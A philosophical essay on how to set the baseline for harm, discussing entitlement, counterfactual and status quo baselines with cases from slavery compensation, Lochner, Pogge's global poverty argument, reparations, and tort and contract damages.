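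Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as "a wrongfully set-back interest" also refers to rights, but as a separate condition. Someone's interests must be set back, *and* the conduct that set them back must violate a right. The second condition excludes losses in fair competition and losses people consent to, but it doesn't set the baseline for measuring the setback. If parents don't feed a child who was already hungry, we still have to decide what level the child's interests have fallen below.

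### What the baseline gets right

The best case for the entitlement baseline is neglect, which the worse-than-nothing account can't count as a harm. A neglected dog is worse off than it would have been if its owner had met his obligations, so neglecting it is a harm, even if he would otherwise have beaten it. Parents who starve a child harm the child for the same reason, so someone who accepts Mill's harm principle can support laws that make parents feed their children.

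The baseline also explains what is wrong with breaking a promise even when it leaves the victim no worse off than before. If a provider fails to perform a promised service that the customer was going to pay for afterwards, the customer is still worse off than if the provider had kept the promise. Contract law normally measures the loss by that comparison.

Preemption is no longer a problem in the case of Bobby Knight. Knight had a duty not to hurt Phil, and if he had fulfilled it, Phil would have been fine. So choking Phil was a harm, even if Knight might otherwise have done something much worse, because this baseline doesn't depend on the attacker's temper.

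This works only because Knight himself would have done the worse thing. In one of Tahzib's examples, C breaks one of V's legs, and if C hadn't, D would have broken both. Unless C also had a duty to stop D, V would have been worse off if C had fulfilled every duty, so C's attack still counts as a benefit. We could avoid this by comparing V's situation with one in which everyone, including D, respects V's rights and V has two good legs. But if a rescuer accidentally breaks V's leg while dragging V away from D, V is again worse off than if everyone had respected V's rights, and the rescuer broke the leg. To avoid saying that the rescuer harmed V overall, we would have to blame D for the shortfall, and the baseline doesn't determine how to divide the blame.

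### Harm without wrongdoing

Immerman objects to the moral-minimum version because an act can be obligatory and still do harm. In his main example, he is out walking with his toddler when an angry dog runs out of a house and is about to attack. The only way to stop it is to throw a rock, which injures the dog's shoulder and makes it run away. As a parent, he has to throw the rock, so throwing it is the moral minimum. The dog is no worse off than it would be if he had done the moral minimum, so the account implies that he doesn't harm it. But he obviously does, since he injures its shoulder.

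His example of the promise to his spouse shows the reverse. Suppose his in-laws' well-being would be 5 if he did nothing for them and 10 if he did what he promised. Instead, he does something smaller that raises it to 8. Measured from the moral minimum, he has harmed them by 2, even though they are 3 better off than if he had done nothing.

The directed-duties version does better with both cases. He made the promise to his spouse, so he may have owed his in-laws nothing. In that case their baseline is 5, and he benefited them. We can say he had a duty to the dog not to injure it, but his duty to protect his child outweighed that duty. If outweighed duties count towards the baseline, the dog's baseline is being uninjured, so the rock harmed it. This seems to describe the case well, since he did nothing wrong overall but did the dog a harm that needed a justification.

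However, this reply fails if the victim had no claim against the harm. Many philosophers think that a murderous attacker forfeits the right not to be killed in self-defence. If so, someone who kills the attacker violates no duty to him, not even an outweighed one, and the directed-duties version implies that the attacker wasn't harmed. Hanna counts justified self-defence among the counterexamples to any account that builds morality into harm. Immerman's example of just punishment raises the same problem if criminals have no claim against the punishment they deserve. The promise example also becomes a problem again if Immerman makes the promise to his in-laws directly. He then owes them 10, so the directed-duties version implies that a present that raises their well-being from 5 to 8 harms them, even if they had forgotten the promise and are delighted.

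Bradley has a more general objection, which Hanna endorses. A boulder that falls on someone harms them in the same way whether or not somebody pushed it. Whether the push was permissible affects how much we should blame the pusher, not how badly off the victim is. Hanna suspects that we are more inclined to call an act harmful when we think it is wrong. He finds this tendency even in Klocksiem, who defends the counterfactual account but argues that Archie doesn't harm Jughead by keeping the hat because giving it to him would have gone beyond Archie's duty. The same tendency might help explain why neglect seems like a harm, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a starving child is in just as bad a condition whether the cause is a famine or cruel parents. Our disapproval might instead explain why we say that the parents *did* the harm.

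Narrowing the baseline from all of A's duties to A's duties to B also creates a problem. In Hanna's example of the stolen medicine, suppose the medicine belonged to a friend who meant it as a gift to the patient. If the only duty the thief violated was to the friend, the directed-duties and prior-rights versions imply that he harmed the friend but not the patient. The moral-minimum version avoids this result, because a thief who met all his obligations would have left the medicine alone. A defender of the narrower versions can reply that the thief also had a duty to the patient not to interfere with her rescue. That's plausible, but the obvious reason to think he had this duty is that interfering would harm her.

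### The circularity argument

This reply would make the account circular. If we define harm in terms of duties, we can't also use harm to explain those duties. The argument goes like this:

1. We say that A must not do *x* because *x* would harm B.
2. On the entitlement baseline, *x* would harm B because it would leave B worse off than if A had done what A owed B.
3. To know whether this is true, we have to know what A owed B, including whether A owed it to B not to do *x*.
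4. So the explanation in step 1 assumes the duty that it was supposed to explain.

The landowner upstream owes the farmer 3 units because of a contract, so we can explain this duty without mentioning harm. The duty not to choke people is harder to explain this way. Suppose our only duty were not to harm anyone, and we measured harm from the moral minimum. If choking Phil is forbidden, Knight's moral minimum leaves Phil unhurt, so choking him is a harm and therefore forbidden. If choking Phil is permitted, refraining is more than Knight has to do, so his moral minimum includes the choking. Phil is then no worse off than the baseline, so the choking is harmless and therefore permitted. Both answers are consistent, and the definition gives us no way to choose between them.

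To avoid the circle, we need a source of duties that is independent of harm. Daskal (2013) explains in *Confining Pogge's Analysis of Global Poverty to Genuinely Negative Duties* that the philosopher Thomas Pogge begins with an account of justice that doesn't depend on harm, then says that imposing unjust institutions harms people. This works only if the account of justice is independent. Patten warns in *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?* that one of Pogge's accounts would be viciously circular if he used it as the baseline, because it defines justice partly by what institutions cause.

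Even if the duties are independent, the duty not to harm becomes redundant, because we have to know what people owe each other before we can say who has harmed whom. Tahzib draws this conclusion about Mill's harm principle. Many liberals think we have a right to freedom of conscience because our thoughts harm nobody else. On a moralised definition, we have to establish the right on some other ground, such as respect for persons, before we can call the thoughts harmless.

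The harm principle also becomes very flexible. Raz argues that the state has a duty to give citizens a good range of valuable options, that it harms them by violating this duty, and that fulfilling the duty is therefore consistent with the harm principle. Tahzib shows that paternalists can use the same argument. If the state has a duty to protect people from their own weakness of will, it harms them by not making them wear seat belts. A medieval theocrat could say that the state has a duty to save people from damnation, and so harms them by not setting up an inquisition. Tahzib excludes the theocrat by requiring the theory of duties to be minimally plausible, or faithful to the motives behind the harm principle. These requirements are sensible, but they rule out the inquisition on grounds other than the concept of harm.

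Tahzib still prefers a moralised definition based on a systematic theory of justice, because he thinks its rivals are worse. He concludes that we should mostly stop talking about harm and argue about the theories directly. He is sympathetic to the view that harm is redundant on non-moral definitions too. If thoughts are harmless because they make nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been, that fact is the explanation, and the word "harmless" adds nothing. That's true, but the redundancy is less serious here, because we can find out whether a person's thoughts make the neighbours worse off without first deciding whether the person has a right to think them.

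McLeod and colleagues connect harm with duties without making the mistake of explaining harm in terms of duties. They hold that harm requires bodily damage, or conditions in the environment, that impair an organism's capacities to meet its needs. Needs don't depend on anyone's duties, and wild animals and plants have needs too. But needs can give rise to duties, such as parents' special duty to meet their children's needs. We can therefore say that a starving child is in a harmed condition without mentioning what anyone owes the child, but we can't yet say who did the harming. The child needs food just as much whether the parents or the neighbours fail to provide it, so we need something else to single out the parents.

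### The collapse argument

The entitlement baseline can single out the parents, but it does so by turning a failure to help into a harm. This is the basis of another objection:

1. A harms B if and only if A leaves B worse off than B would have been had A done what A owed B.
2. A sometimes owes B aid.
3. If A owes B aid and withholds it, B ends up worse off than if A had done what A owed B.
4. So whenever A withholds aid that A owes B, A harms B.

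Most people think harming is worse than failing to help, other things being equal. But if the argument is sound, the only failures to help that aren't harms are those where nobody owed any help. The common view then implies only that violating a duty is worse than not violating one, which is true but trivial.

In Immerman's example of the niece at the beach, suppose that her lifetime total would be 90 if her uncle watched her and 20 if she drowned. She ends up 70 below the baseline whether he ignores her and she drowns or he holds her under the water, so the harm is the same in both cases. We can still think that drowning her is worse, but we have to say that it is worse to *do* a harm than to *allow* one. The argument therefore leaves the distinction between killing and letting die intact, but we can't draw it by saying that the killer harmed her and the careless uncle merely failed to help.

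Patten calls a similar move "relabeling". He is replying to Pogge's claim that rich countries violate a duty not to harm the world's poor, but his point applies more widely. People who reject a duty to help because it is too demanding have the same reason to reject a duty not to harm that includes helping, since renaming the duty doesn't make it less demanding.

Calling a failure to aid a harm doesn't make the duty to aid any stricter either. Daskal shows this with institutional versions of the duty not to kill and the duty to rescue. If we mustn't kill people, we also shouldn't take part in institutions that do, and if we must rescue people, we shouldn't take part in institutions that leave them to die. Daskal argues that this last duty, though it looks like a prohibition, gets its force from the duty to rescue. Someone who doesn't think rescuing people is especially important won't think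 it especially important to avoid institutions that don't rescue them. If Daskal is right, people who accept the collapse argument should conclude that some duties not to harm are no stricter than duties to aid, rather than that duties to aid are as strict as the duty not to kill. We then can't tell how bad something is just from the fact that it counts as a harm.

### Testing the premises

Premise 3 is not always true. If the uncle ignores his niece but a lifeguard pulls her out at once, he has violated his duty without leaving her any worse off. The same is true if she was too far out for him to save. The conclusion therefore covers only failures that made a difference, but we usually have such failures in mind when we say that failing to help is less bad than harming.

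Premise 2 is more controversial. Davis (2024) defends "rights minimalism", on which morality prohibits some actions but never requires us to do anything for others unless we have voluntarily accepted the requirement. On this view, a stranger who lets a child drown owes the child nothing and so doesn't harm the child. But Bauhn holds that if only you can save the child's life, and doing so requires no sacrifice, the child has a right to your help. If Bauhn is right, the stranger violates a duty and the collapse argument applies. The argument still applies to promises on Davis's view, because a promise is a voluntarily accepted requirement. Someone who promises a friend a gift and doesn't deliver it leaves the friend worse off than if they had received what they were owed, and so harms them.

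We also have duties to aid that we don't owe to anyone in particular. Suppose you must give something to charity but may choose whom to help. If you give nothing, you have done wrong, but you didn't owe the money to any individual, so on the directed-duties version you haven't harmed anybody. On the moral-minimum version, we have to work out whom you would have helped if you had done your duty, and count those people as your victims. This is odd, since you may have chosen them only because they were near the top of a list.

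### Changing the baseline

If premises 2 and 3 are true in enough cases, someone who wants to keep a substantial distinction between harming and failing to help has to reject or restrict premise 1.

One option is to include in the baseline only what the person already had a right to. On Pavel's baseline, many of the harms that people attribute to rich countries are benefits withheld. There may still be a moral case for providing these benefits, but Pavel thinks it will be a very different one. Similarly, we could say that a robber harms his victim, while a stranger who ignores a drowning child only withholds a benefit, even if the stranger acts very badly.

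This restores the distinction but gives up the baseline's greatest advantage. A child's claim to be fed is a claim to aid, so if we leave out such claims, parents who starve their child merely withhold a benefit. If we include the claim to be fed, we have to explain why a drowning child's claim to an easy rescue isn't a prior right too. We can't say that rights over our bodies and property come first because they protect us from harm, since we are using these rights to define harm. Somebody could argue for this order on other grounds, but people who disagree about duties to aid will probably disagree about those grounds too.

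Another option is to count special duties to aid, such as those of parents, lifeguards and people who have made promises, but not a general duty to help strangers. This is close to the common law, at least as *The Case for a Duty to Rescue* (Weinrib 1980) describes it. Without a special relationship, a person has no legal duty to rescue, because the law distinguishes inflicting harm from failing to prevent it. The restriction also fits Bauhn's view that people with a special relationship to a child have the primary duty to rescue that child. If they refuse and a stranger has to step in, they are responsible both for failing the child and for leaving the stranger to make up for it.

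With this restriction, parents who starve a child harm the child, while a passing stranger doesn't harm anyone by failing to help. Most people would probably want these verdicts. But the collapse argument still applies within special relationships. An uncle who agreed to watch his niece harms her whether he ignores her or drowns her, so we still need the distinction between doing and allowing to explain why drowning her is worse.

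We also have to explain why a special duty can turn a failure to help into a harm when a general duty can't. In the uncle's case, one explanation is that he led the girl's parents to stop watching her. If he had refused, they would have watched her themselves or found somebody else, and she would have lived. But this explanation compares her death with what would have happened if he had never agreed, so it applies the counterfactual baseline. It also doesn't cover parents who neglect their own child when nobody else would have looked after the child.

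It may be better to keep the entitlement baseline only for compensation. A court can measure a loss as *w*(A fulfils A's duties to B) − *w*(actual) without implying that everyone who causes such a loss has violated an especially strict duty. The court has to establish the duty before it measures the loss, so the baseline isn't circular here. A court can also order people to pay for failing to help if they had a legal duty to help, so it doesn't matter that the baseline counts such failures as harms.

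This option requires us to use different baselines for different purposes. If we assign each baseline to its purpose in advance, we aren't switching baselines to get the verdict we want. But we could still move from one to the other without noticing. For example, the claim that the owner harmed the farmer by 2 units may be a good reason to make the owner pay for 2 units, but it doesn't follow that the owner did something as serious as draining 2 units from the farmer's own tank.

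Finally, we could accept the collapse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, believe that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, so they have little reason to resist. Almost all other philosophers disagree, but they can also accept the collapse if they rely on the distinction between doing and allowing instead. But they can't then use "we must not harm people" as a minimal principle that everyone, including libertarians, already accepts, because with an entitlement baseline the principle includes every duty to aid whose violation would leave somebody worse off.

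### Feit on failing to benefit

Neil Feit reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning duties. In *Harming by Failing to Benefit*, Feit (2017) defends the counterfactual account in cases like that of the golf clubs, where critics say that one person merely fails to benefit another. Feit argues that these are harms, which he calls preventive harms. He thinks we can explain away our intuition that nobody is harmed.

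His view and the entitlement baseline both blur the line between harming and failing to benefit, but they classify different cases as harms.

| Case | Entitlement baseline | Counterfactual baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A changes his mind about a gift that he didn't owe B and would otherwise have given | No harm | Harm |
| A decides to withhold aid that he owed B and would otherwise have given | Harm | Harm |
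| A neglects a dog that he would otherwise have beaten | Harm | Benefit |

The first case matters most for the collapse argument. Davis can limit the argument by denying that we owe each other much aid, but this reply doesn't work against Feit, because on Feit's view A harms B even if A owed B nothing.

Like Hanna, Feit therefore has to allow that a large harm need not be especially wrong. He argues that his account is consistent with various plausible views about the moral significance of harm. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (*Theoria*, 2023) argues that this defence fails. The underlying objection is that the counterfactual account doesn't fit standard views about why harm matters, and that giving harm a smaller role in moral theory isn't an adequate reply.

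A defender of Feit's view needs something other than the size of the loss to explain why it's worse to withhold food from your own child than to withhold a fortune from a friend. The obvious explanation is that you owed your child the food but didn't owe your friend the money. Duties therefore matter after all, but only to how serious a harm is, not to whether there was one. An advantage of this view is that we can say Immerman's rock harmed the attacking dog even though he was right to throw it.

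## Whether an unjust status quo can set the baseline

To use the entitlement baseline, we have to know what people owe each other, and people disagree about that. A status quo baseline seems to avoid the dispute, because we measure gains and losses from how things already are. But how things already are may be the result of theft, conquest or slavery. "Status quo" can also mean several things:

- present holdings, or what people actually have now
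- existing legal rights, or what the law now entitles them to
- the continuation of current trends, or what they will have if nobody changes course

Suppose a fisherman catches 100 tonnes a year. His licence allows him 120, but overfishing is shrinking the stock, and on current trends he will catch only 80 next year. The government cuts his licence to 90 so that the stock can recover, and he catches all 90. His catch is 10 tonnes below his present holdings and 30 below his existing legal rights, but 10 above the current trend.

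### Reasons to start from the present

People take out mortgages and choose careers on the assumption that they will keep their homes and incomes, so a sudden loss can ruin plans that a missed gain would have left intact. But suppose a family has lived for thirty years in a house that the grandfather stole. Their plans are a good reason to give them time to move, and perhaps some help with the cost, but not to count the full value of the house as their loss when the rightful owners get it back. The owners had plans too, and the grandfather had little reason to rely on keeping a house he knew wasn't his.

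A second argument is that we can often agree on who has what without agreeing on who should have it. This helps officials who have to act while people still disagree about what justice requires. But we still need a moral reason to treat departures from present holdings as losses that need justifying. A baseline of present holdings also isn't neutral when those holdings are in dispute. If the family and the rightful owners disagree about who should have the house, the baseline favours the family.

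We can also test a change from the status quo by whether everyone affected freely agrees to it. If they do, it probably leaves nobody worse off. But suppose a slave owner's well-being is 80 and his slave's is 10, and that freeing the slave would put them at 50 and 60. The owner will refuse unless somebody makes up his loss of 30. If both men had started out free, the slave would have refused to move from 60 to 10. Requiring unanimous consent would therefore keep slavery in place where it already exists, even though it would prevent anyone from introducing it. A refusal should block a change only if the person has a right to refuse, and we can't work out who has that right from what people now hold.

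These arguments are strongest for routine decisions, such as a small tax change, where most people accept existing holdings as roughly legitimate. They are much weaker when the complaint is about the holdings themselves.

### Compensation for slave owners

The British Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833. According to *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43*, a Bank of England paper, abolition freed more than 800,000 people, and the government set aside £20 million (about £2 billion in 2022 prices) to pay slave owners for the loss of their "property", or about £25 for each person freed. The National Archives' *1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims* describes the forms on which owners recorded the number and value of the people they held, sorted into classes such as field labourers. Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* notes that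 the freed people received no compensation.

Most of the freed people also had to keep working for their former owners without pay, under a system called apprenticeship. Parliament planned for this to last up to six years, but it ended in 1838. The historian Hilary Beckles, cited in the law firm Leigh Day's article *Unequal*, values this labour at £27 million. On these figures, the owners received £47 million in money and work, and the freed people supplied more than half of it.

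The 1833 Act, as quoted by Full Fact, compensated those "at present entitled to the Services of the Slaves". This sets the baseline at existing legal rights, which explains why the owners received money and the freed people didn't. Compared with their legal positions before the Act, the owners lost something valuable and the freed people gained.

To see what other baselines would have required, suppose a field labourer had worked for one owner for twenty years. A free labourer would have earned £5 a year more than the cost of the food and lodging the owner provided. The owner claims the average of £25.

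| Baseline | The owner's loss from abolition | What the freed labourer could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Existing legal rights | £25 | Nothing, because freedom is an improvement |
| Continuation of current trends | Less than £25, if slavery was likely to end soon anyway | Nothing, because freedom came no later than it would have done |
| What each person was owed | Nothing, because nobody has a right to own people | £100 in earnings, and more for lost liberty and any injuries |

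If Parliament had used the last baseline, the owner would have owed the labourer at least £100 instead of receiving compensation. The state might have owed part of that sum, because the state had enforced slavery by law.

One defence of the payment is that owners had relied on a law that Parliament upheld. As with the stolen house, that reliance could justify some help with the transition, but not paying owners the full value of what they gave up. The owners also had plenty of warning, since they had campaigned for compensation for three decades, according to IBW21's *British Treasury's tweet shows slavery still misunderstood*, a reprinted commentary. Many abolitionists opposed compensation because paying for slaves seemed to concede that one person could own another.

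A better defence is that the payment was the price of passing the law. The Bank of England paper describes it as part of a compromise that helped to secure abolition. We can pay a kidnapper's ransom without believing that a rescue would wrong the kidnapper, and £20 million may have been worth paying to end slavery sooner. But on this defence, the money was a ransom rather than compensation for a harm. The defence also doesn't explain why the freed people received nothing, because paying the owners didn't cancel what anyone owed to the people they had enslaved.

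### Is the existing distribution neutral?

In "Lochner's Legacy" (1987), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticises a similar use of existing legal rights in constitutional law. The article is about *Lochner v. New York*, a 1905 Supreme Court case over a New York law that banned bakery employees from working more than 10 hours a day or 60 hours a week. As Reason's *Lochner and Liberty* recounts, the Court struck down the limit by five votes to four, ruling that it violated liberty of contract.

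Many critics of the decision accuse the judges of activism, meaning that they overrode an elected legislature without good legal grounds. David Bernstein's *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003) summarises a different diagnosis by Sunstein, who argues that the judges thought markets governed by the common law (the judge-made law of property and contract) were part of nature and used them as the baseline for judging government action. Leaving bakers to their contracts then looked like doing nothing, while limiting their hours looked like taking something from employers to give to workers.

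Sunstein replies that the government was already doing something. Bakers accept long hours partly because they need wages to buy food, and they need to buy it because property law stops them from taking it. *The Partial Constitution*, a review of Sunstein's later book of that name, explains his view that such background laws have shaped the distribution of resources in America for centuries. As with the landowner's gates, what counts as doing nothing depends on existing arrangements, which for a government are the laws it already enforces.

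Bernstein disputes Sunstein's history of *Lochner*. He denies that the judges considered the common law natural or were trying to protect the existing distribution of wealth. He also denies that the Court later abandoned *Lochner* because it realised that government inaction was the wrong baseline. In *Reply*, Sunstein (2003) concedes that his own article was not legal history and calls Bernstein's extremely valuable, but he still thinks that the Court used common law baselines to question legislation. He points out that, between 1905 and 1937, the Court held that the states' general power to regulate did not extend to minimum wages or maximum hours.

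Even if none of the judges thought that property law was natural, Sunstein would still be right that a government isn't necessarily neutral when it leaves existing holdings alone. But the fact that laws helped to produce a distribution doesn't make it unjust. A defender of liberty of contract can agree that people invented contract law and still argue that it is good law. Sunstein's argument shows only that the defender has to make that case, since the law without the limit on hours needs a justification as much as the law with it.

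Sunstein extends the argument to people's preferences, which past laws have also shaped. This is riskier. If voters' present wishes deserve little weight because earlier governments influenced them, it's hard to see whose wishes a democratic government should follow instead.

### Global poverty

Sunstein and Bernstein disagree about the laws of one country, while Thomas Pogge makes a similar argument about the rules that govern trade, borrowing and the sale of natural resources between countries. He accepts for the sake of argument that the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help, and claims that rich countries violate the stricter duty by upholding unjust institutions.

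In *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?*, Mathias Risse considers three benchmarks for this claim and argues that none supports it.

- The historical benchmark compares the poor with people in the past. In 1820, Risse reports, 75% of the world's population lived on less than a dollar a day, adjusted for prices. By about 2000 it was slightly more than 20%. Average life expectancy rose from 49 to 66 between 1950 and 1999.
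- The counterfactual benchmark compares them with how they would have fared if Europeans had never conquered other continents. Risse thinks we know nothing about this, because it depends on what people who were never born would have done. We can estimate how Poland would have developed outside the European Union by looking at similar countries, but we have no second world to compare with this one.
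- The fairness benchmark compares them with people in an imaginary state of nature who have fair shares of resources. Risse objects that this could show only that things are not as they should be, not who is to blame.

He concludes that only the historical benchmark is usable, and that by this benchmark the global order has greatly benefited the poor. But a comparison with the past has the same fault here as it did with Immerman's sick patient. It doesn't separate the effects of the global order from everything else that happened, including medical discoveries that people might have made under other rules.

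Pogge replies in *Baselines for Determining Harm* that he uses none of these benchmarks. On his account, rich countries harm the global poor to the extent that the poor are worse off than anyone would be if the global order were just. To keep this account widely acceptable, he uses a minimal standard of justice, which requires only that institutions fulfil human rights as far as is reasonably possible.

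Pogge asks us to imagine a world with our distribution of income whose inhabitants have just come into existence. The powerful impose rules that give them 80% of the world's income, although 79% would leave enough for everyone else to meet their basic needs. He thinks the poor obviously have the stronger claim to the disputed 1%. Anyone who agrees about the imaginary world but not about ours must think that our history makes the difference.

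The present shares may seem right only because we are used to them. We can check for this with Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's reversal test, in which we ask people who oppose a change in one direction whether they would welcome a change in the other. Someone who thinks it would be bad for the rich to have either 79% or 81% should explain why 80% is right. There may be an explanation, such as the cost of changing the rules. Nebel also argues, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, that a bias towards existing things of value can be rational. That is plausible for an old building or a friendship, but a percentage of world income doesn't seem worth cherishing because it exists.

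Risse anticipates a problem for his historical benchmark. African Americans were better off under Jim Crow, the laws that enforced racial segregation in the American South, than under slavery, but the laws still harmed them. Pogge extends the point to slavery itself. Even if by 1845 the proportion of slaves in the United States had been falling, their food had been improving and brutal treatment had become rarer, the slaves' claim to freedom would have been no weaker.

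Risse answers that segregation gave one group an inferior status within a single society, and that we can identify who was responsible. Pogge replies that there is now a global society too, and that its most powerful members are responsible for its rules. He grants that no law singles out the poor as a group, but doubts that this matters. If the United States had enslaved people because of unpaid debts instead of race, slavery would still have been unjust, however much conditions had improved.

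Pogge is right that an improving trend doesn't show that nobody is being harmed. But his comparison with slavery is less helpful for assigning blame. Slave owners and the governments that supported them plainly kept people enslaved, whereas it is much harder to tell how much poverty international rules cause.

### Two versions of a just world

Patten argues that the harm measured by Pogge's baseline depends on what makes a global order just. On a procedural version, the rules have to be fair, so rich countries can't, for example, protect their own farmers while making poor countries open their markets. Patten supposes that poverty kills 18 million people a year under the actual rules and would kill 2 million under fair ones, which would make the actual rules responsible for 16 million deaths a year. He doesn't find this figure credible, because governments often neglect their poorest citizens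 even when international rules favour them. If many people would still be poor under fair rules, Pogge needs a duty to help them as well as a duty not to harm them.

On a substantive version, an order is just only if nobody is avoidably below a minimum standard of living. Patten illustrates the difference with two countries, Rich and Poor. Neither restricts trade, but some people in Poor are below the minimum. They would all rise above it if Poor could protect its industries while Rich kept its markets open. The existing rules are procedurally fair, so Rich harms nobody on the procedural version, but on the substantive version it harms the people below the minimum by not making this concession. Patten objects that this turns a duty to help into a duty not to harm, which is the collapse argument on a global scale.

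He adds that the wealthy citizens of Poor might be able to end its poverty through domestic reforms. If so, it seems unfair to say that Rich is doing the harm when those citizens are neglecting their duties. Pogge (2005), in *Severe Poverty as a Violation of Negative Duties*, accepts that rich citizens of poor countries typically share responsibility, both for global rules and for their own country's institutions. This is a reasonable answer, although it doesn't settle how to divide the responsibility.

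*An Objection to Pogge*, a set of lecture notes, quotes Pogge's reply to the objection about duties to help. He rejects a merely formal standard of justice and holds that a just order can't foreseeably produce massive, avoidable failures to fulfil human rights. But he describes this requirement as "a negative constraint on which institutional schemes it is permissible to impose". People who impose no institutions on anyone can't violate it, so it isn't a general duty to help. Pogge allows that we may also have a duty to create shared institutions where human rights require them, but he leaves that question aside.

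This distinguishes his view from a duty to help everyone in need, but it has an odd consequence. Suppose Rich stops trading with Poor, and even more people in Poor fall below the minimum. If Rich no longer imposes any rules on Poor, it satisfies Pogge's constraint even though the poor are worse off than they were under free trade.

Daskal thinks the problem lies in Pogge's test of whether poverty is foreseeable and avoidable. An institution can fail this test merely by not preventing poverty, and for Daskal the duty to avoid such institutions is no stricter than a duty to help. Pogge himself says that supporting institutions that leave the effects of natural disadvantages unrelieved might not violate the duty not to harm. To show that rich countries do more than fail to help, then, we need evidence of what particular rules cause, as well as a picture of a just world.

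### Reparations and people who would not have existed

Pogge's baseline makes no use of history, so it can't show that anyone owes reparations for a past wrong. Winterbottom (2012), in *Corrective Justice, Harm, and Reparations for Historical Injustice*, is about wrongs whose perpetrators and direct victims are all dead. He examines the claim that these wrongs harm people who are alive now, and argues that the relevant notion of harm is the counterfactual one. For a living descendant D, the loss would be

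*w*(D without the injustice) − *w*(D as things are).

Suppose Parliament freed D's ancestors from slavery without compensating them. To work out her loss, we would have to know how she would have fared if nobody had enslaved them, and Risse's doubts about a world without European conquest apply here too. We could compare D with people whose ancestors were never slaves, but this would not measure the gap between D's life and the life she would otherwise have had.

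The non-identity problem is a deeper difficulty. Slavery determined where D's ancestors lived and whom they met. Without it, they would have had different children, and D would never have existed. The first term in the formula is then undefined. If we set it to zero, and D's life is worth living, the formula implies that slavery benefited her. Winterbottom doesn't think we can avoid this problem by choosing another account of harm, because he holds that the duty to repair a wrongful harm depends on the counterfactual account.

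Bernard Boxill and George Sher independently developed a reply that Winterbottom calls the chain-harm argument. It replaces the remote comparison with a series of nearer ones:

1. The state owed compensation to the people it freed, and did not pay.
2. After a freed woman had conceived a child, the state still owed her the money. Paying it then would have given that same child a better start in life.
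3. By continuing not to pay, the state harmed the child, so it owed the child compensation too.
4. The state did not pay the child either, and this harmed the next generation in the same way.

Each comparison is between two possible lives of somebody who already exists, so the non-identity problem doesn't arise. But to calculate the loss, we have to know how much of each payment would have reached the next generation. If the original debt was £100 and half of every payment would have benefited the recipient's child, the child's loss is £50, the grandchild's is £25, and after five generations only about £3 is left. Interest would offset this decline. With 25 years to a generation, a rate of about 2.8% a year would keep the claim at £100, and a higher rate would make it grow. A small change in the share passed on or the interest rate can therefore greatly change what D can claim.

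The argument also relies mostly on the more recent failures to pay. A related difficulty, which Winterbottom calls the attribution problem, is to explain why we should focus on the historical injustice and not on injustices that happened since. Boxill and Sher can answer that the later failures were wrong only because the state already owed a debt for the historical injustice.

Winterbottom mentions two other grounds for reparations, which don't require D to be worse off. One is that people should give up what they have gained from an injustice. This avoids asking how D would have fared, but we still have to ask how rich the present holders would have been without the gains, unless we can trace particular property. The other is that D has inherited her ancestors' claim. An unpaid debt can pass to an heir even if she would never have been born had the debtor paid on time. The amount D inherits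 still depends on what her ancestors were owed in 1834, which is nothing if we measure from their legal rights under slavery.

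## Measuring loss in tort and contract

English law measures the loss from a tort, such as carelessly injuring somebody, by one rule and the loss from a broken contract by another. Other common law countries start from much the same rules.

*Livingstone v Rawyards Coal Co* (1880) is the usual source for the tort rule. A company had taken coal from under Livingstone's land without permission, and his claim reached the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom. Lord Blackburn said that damages should put people, as nearly as possible, in the position they would have been in if they had not suffered the wrong. If *w* now stands for someone's financial position, the award is

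*w*(without the wrong) − *w*(actual).

Tort law's baseline removes only the wrong, not everything the wrongdoer did. If a driver hits a pedestrian while speeding, the court imagines the driver going at a careful speed, not staying at home. What the driver would otherwise have done doesn't matter, so he can't reduce the damages by saying that he would have been drunk if he hadn't been speeding. Tort law therefore avoids the problem that the example of Bobby Knight's temper raises for the counterfactual baseline.

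Livingstone's case fits the rule less neatly. His plot was too small for him to mine, so if the company had kept out, he would have had coal that he couldn't dig up. He still received a payment for the coal, as well as damages for harm to the houses above it. The payment for the coal makes sense if we compare his position with one in which the company asked for permission and paid for it. In 2018, the UK Supreme Court justified such payments by saying that the owner loses a valuable right to control how other people use the property. That is convincing, but it makes the loss depend on what Livingstone owned rather than on how he would have fared if the company had left him alone.

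The contract rule comes from an 1848 dispute over a house in Croydon. According to Trans-Lex's *Robinson v. Harman*, which reproduces the law report, Harman agreed to let the house to Robinson for 21 years at £110 a year, considerably less than it was worth. He told Robinson's solicitor that it was his property "out and out". In fact, his father had left it to trustees, and Harman had a right only to half the rent during his lifetime. The solicitor's bill came to just under £16. Harman paid £25 into court and argued that he owed nothing for the loss of a good bargain, but the jury awarded another £200 and the judges upheld the verdict. Baron Parke, one of the judges, said that damages should put the victim of a broken contract in the same situation "as if the contract had been performed". The award is then

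*w*(promise kept) − *w*(actual).

Parke recognised an exception. If someone agreed to sell land in good faith but turned out not to have good title to it, the buyer could recover only expenses. The buyer's baseline therefore depended on the seller's state of mind. It was the position the buyer would have been in without the contract if the seller had acted in good faith, and the position with the promise kept if not. Parliament abolished the exception for England and Wales in 1989.

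Both rules are forms of the entitlement baseline, but they give different results because tort and contract impose different duties. Tort law mostly forbids making people worse off, so a person who receives what it requires is usually no better off than if they had never met the other party. A contract often requires one party to make the other better off.

### Three measures for a broken promise

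*The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages* (Fuller and Perdue, 1936) distinguishes three interests that a court might protect when someone breaks a contract. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay 100 for a machine that would be worth 150 to him. He pays 20 in advance and spends 15 preparing his workshop. The seller then refuses to deliver, and the preparations are useless for anything else.

The buyer is now 35 worse off than before he made the contract. If the seller had delivered, the buyer would have spent 115 and had a machine worth 150, so he would have been 35 better off. The expectation measure gives him the difference between these two positions, which is 70. The reliance measure gives him 35, the amount he lost by relying on the promise. The restitution measure makes the seller return the 20 the buyer gave him.

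| Measure | What the court tries to bring about | Damages | Buyer's final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | The buyer is as well off as if the seller had delivered | 70 | 35 ahead |
| Reliance | The buyer is as well off as if he had never relied on the promise | 35 | Level |
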